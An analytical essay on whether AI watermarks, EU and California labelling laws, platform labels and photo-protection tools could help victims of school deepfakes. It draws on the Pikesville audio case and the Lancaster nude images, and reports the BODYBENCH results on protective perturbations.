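In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can upload a file and check it for SynthID, a watermark that most fakes may not contain. Rijo reports that the site detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Romero (2026) writes in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models should follow "soon".

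A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose a principal thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or AI-made, and that one in five fakes comes from a tool whose mark the website can read. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the detector misses almost no marks, finding a mark should raise her estimate that the clip is fake from 50% to 99.5%. Finding none should lower it only to about 44%. The deputy's search in Thibodaux found nothing, which was similarly weak evidence.

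False alarms can do damage too, because a school could dismiss a pupil's video of a real assault as AI-made. Google says people make a million checks a day across its products. If nearly all those files were unmarked, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. The website's false-positive rate isn't public, although Google describes false alarms as very rare. The website sensibly advises collecting other evidence before making a decision.

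### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Another law firm, COBALT, notes that content in circulation before 2 August needs no mark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to meeting this duty. Companies that sign it generally have to use both a signed record and an invisible watermark, because no single method yet meets all the law's requirements. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, interprets the code's optional measure on fuller records as a reference to C2PA, though the code doesn't require C2PA. The Commission says about 190 organisations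 had signed by the end of July.

The code requires less for text. Plain text can't carry an attached record, and signatories have to watermark it only when it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Even then, the watermark may be less reliable. A few lines in which a girl seems to confess to stealing could therefore have neither a record nor a watermark.

Article 50 also requires some users of AI, whom the Act calls deployers, to label deepfakes openly. But the Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so a boy who makes a fake of a classmate for his friends has no duty to label it. The company whose tool he uses still has to mark it.

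California's AI Transparency Act places similar duties on providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in what their tools make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Amendments signed in October 2025 set the start date for these duties as 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendments also require large platforms to show users whether a file carries provenance data, and forbid the platforms from knowingly stripping it.

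### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

A mark that no app shows to viewers helps only people who already suspect a fake. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

Indicator ran a larger test the same autumn, posting more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled only about 30% of the posts. That is better than the Post's result of one platform in eight, but the tests are hard to compare because the Post used a single video.

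Both tests came before the new duties in Europe and California, so platforms may do better now. California's rule should help most because it applies to platforms, while the European marking duty falls on the companies that make the tools. But the tests covered public posts, and most of the images in the school cases spread through private messages or were shown on someone's phone, so a label under a YouTube video is weak evidence of what a pupil would see in a class chat.

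### How a mark could have helped at Pikesville

Of the school cases, a readable watermark would have helped most with the faked recording of Eric Eiswert, because police took 99 days to say publicly that it wasn't authentic. If the cloning website had added a watermark that survived the editing, and a public detector could have read it, someone could have checked the clip on the first morning.

SynthID's detector also shows which segments of a recording contain the mark. This would have been especially useful at Pikesville, where the spliced clip could have contained some real remarks. If the detector had found the mark in every insult, it would have been very hard to argue that the clip was made from a secret recording of a real rant.

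The superintendent could then have told parents that an AI tool had produced the voice, instead of condemning the comments as if they were real. Albert, the assistant principal whom listeners took to be "Kathy", would have had the same evidence. Neither of them would have had to wait for detectives to search Darien's phone.

However, the clip reached an account with 250,000 followers within a day, and the people who shared it had no reason to check it first. Some listeners would probably have kept believing it even after learning it was fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the viewers who knew a video was fake still relied on it. A watermark is more useful for helping an institution decide whether to suspend someone than for calming a crowd.

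A mark also wouldn't have shown who made the recording. To identify that person, police would still have needed the email account and the phone, or a different kind of mark.

### Sexual images that everyone knows are fake

A label can do little about depiction harm, because a girl's classmates usually already know that AI made the picture. The label doesn't make anybody forget the picture or give the girl a say in whether they look at it.

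Some experimental evidence suggests that labels work differently for sexual content. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Kugler and Pace asked Americans to judge various deepfake videos, some of them labeled as fictional. The label made non-sexual videos seem substantially less wrong, but did not do the same for pornographic ones. We would expect this if sexual deepfakes wrong people mainly by depicting them without consent, as Benn argues.

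But these participants judged how wrong the videos were, not how much the people shown would suffer. A direct test would compare what happens to victims of labelled and unlabelled fakes, but researchers can't ethically spread fake nudes of real pupils. They could instead ask whether viewers of a labelled picture of an invented person would still mock or avoid her. Consistent with the survey, Ding and colleagues note that early face-swap images were less realistic than today's and still did extreme harm to the people they depicted.

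A readable mark could still help some victims. The woman whose manager mistook a fake account for her side business could have shown him the result of a check for the mark. A mark might also reassure the Lancaster mother who worried that an employer would find the pictures years later, although the new duties don't cover images made in 2023 and 2024.

The school cases also raise two practical problems. The first is that somebody has to have the file and upload it. In Thibodaux the girls had no image to check, and an adult who uploaded a sexual image of a 13-year-old to a website could be committing a crime. Google says it deletes uploads after giving a result, but it keeps a fingerprint of each one for 24 hours. Checking such an image with a forensic tool that runs on a police computer would be safer.

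The tool may also leave its images unmarked. The operator of a nudification tool is unlikely to follow a transparency code, and Europe now bans such tools anyway. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of altered open models that people have built to make sexual deepfakes. Stability AI has used a watermark with its open models, but Gowal and colleagues say it is difficult to track how widely people use the watermark. Most companies that reliably mark their images also try to block nudes of classmates.

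### Marks that identify an account

A watermark can carry a message as well as signal that AI made a picture. The version of SynthID that Google tested holds 136 bits. Giving each of a billion accounts a different number takes only 30 bits, so a company could easily add the user's number to every picture.

The number would usually be readable. After everyday changes, the decoder read 99.6% of bits correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read all 30 bits correctly about 88% of the time. Storing each bit three times and taking the majority would raise this to more than 99% and still fit within 136 bits. But errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, so repetition would help less than calculated.

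This could matter a great deal in a school, where a victim may unknowingly see the person responsible every day, as the girls at Lancaster did.

The number threatens privacy because it goes into every picture, including harmless ones. A pupil may want to publish an anonymous cartoon about the headteacher, or a picture about being gay that her parents mustn't trace to her. If a school could look up the account, it could identify her as easily as it could identify a bully. Companies would also have a way to identify the maker of every AI picture in circulation, which governments could demand and hackers could steal.

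Existing rules address part of this risk. California's law forbids the public detection tool from revealing provenance data that could identify a user. The European code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of their signed records. It would be much easier to defend a number that means nothing without the company's own files, and that the company reveals only under a court order, than one that a headteacher could look up.

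Even then, the number should only be a lead. It identifies an account, which may belong to a parent or a whole family. A misread number could point to a stranger, but if a company assigns only a small fraction of the possible numbers, a misread one will almost always belong to nobody. Somebody might also forge a mark to frame a classmate. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company could guard against forgery by also requiring the picture to match a stored fingerprint of something its tool made.

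A company that keeps such a fingerprint of each picture, together with the account that made it, could answer a warrant without putting a number in the picture. OpenAI's internal search can already trace a Sora video back to the app. A company can also delete the fingerprints after a year, while a number in a picture lasts as long as the picture. Gowal and colleagues warn that fingerprint matching produces more false positives as the database grows, which is another reason to delete fingerprints eventually.

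I don't think account marks are worth using for this purpose. The operators of nudification tools wouldn't add them, so the marks would mostly identify people who had made something else. A mark that identifies only the tool would be better. It reveals nothing about the user, and the Lancaster families could have used it to find out which companies to sue, instead of being left with ten unnamed ones.

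### Protecting photographs before posting them

Some researchers have tried to protect the original photograph instead. Their programs add noise that people can barely see, which is meant to make AI editing tools fail. If this worked, a girl could post a beach photo, and a classmate who tried to make a fake nude from it would get a useless result.

Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four such programs against nudification in *BODYBENCH*. They note that earlier tests had mostly used harmless edits, such as changing the background. To avoid making nudes of real people, they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who don't exist, with equal numbers of men and women from 27 nationalities.

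They then gave the protected pictures to an image model and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means no nudity or exposed skin. Each program has to assume something about how somebody will edit the picture. The table shows the average score when that assumption was exactly right, and when the actual edit differed from it a little or a lot:

| Protection | Assumption exactly right | Slightly different edit | Very different edit |
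|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when it was set up for the edit that was later made, which the person posting the photograph can't know in advance. Even in that ideal case, pictures protected with PhotoGuard or DiffusionGuard scored worse than unprotected pictures. DiffVax did somewhat better than no protection in the ideal case, but it left obvious noise that few teenagers would accept in a picture they wanted to post.

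Three of the programs did make the face in the result much less like the original, according to face-comparison software. Qiwei and colleagues don't consider this enough protection if the body is still sexualised. A changed face would help even less in a class, where pupils may recognise a girl by her hair or her bedroom, or the boy who made the picture may tell them who she is.

The test used one fairly old image model, the same one that the four programs' developers had used. Real services use many others, and Qiwei and colleagues expect the protections to work worse on those. The scores may also overstate how well the programs work, because the noise sometimes led the detection software to miss exposed skin. Still, the results don't show that protection is impossible, and testing against the edits that people actually make could lead to a better program.

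For now, a pupil can't rely on any of these programs. Even a perfect one would protect only the pictures she had treated before posting them. The boys in Lancaster also used school photos, yearbooks and FaceTime calls, and a classmate can take a new photograph of her at lunch. A school could reasonably publish fewer pictures of its pupils, but it should never suggest that a victim is to blame for leaving her photographs unprotected.
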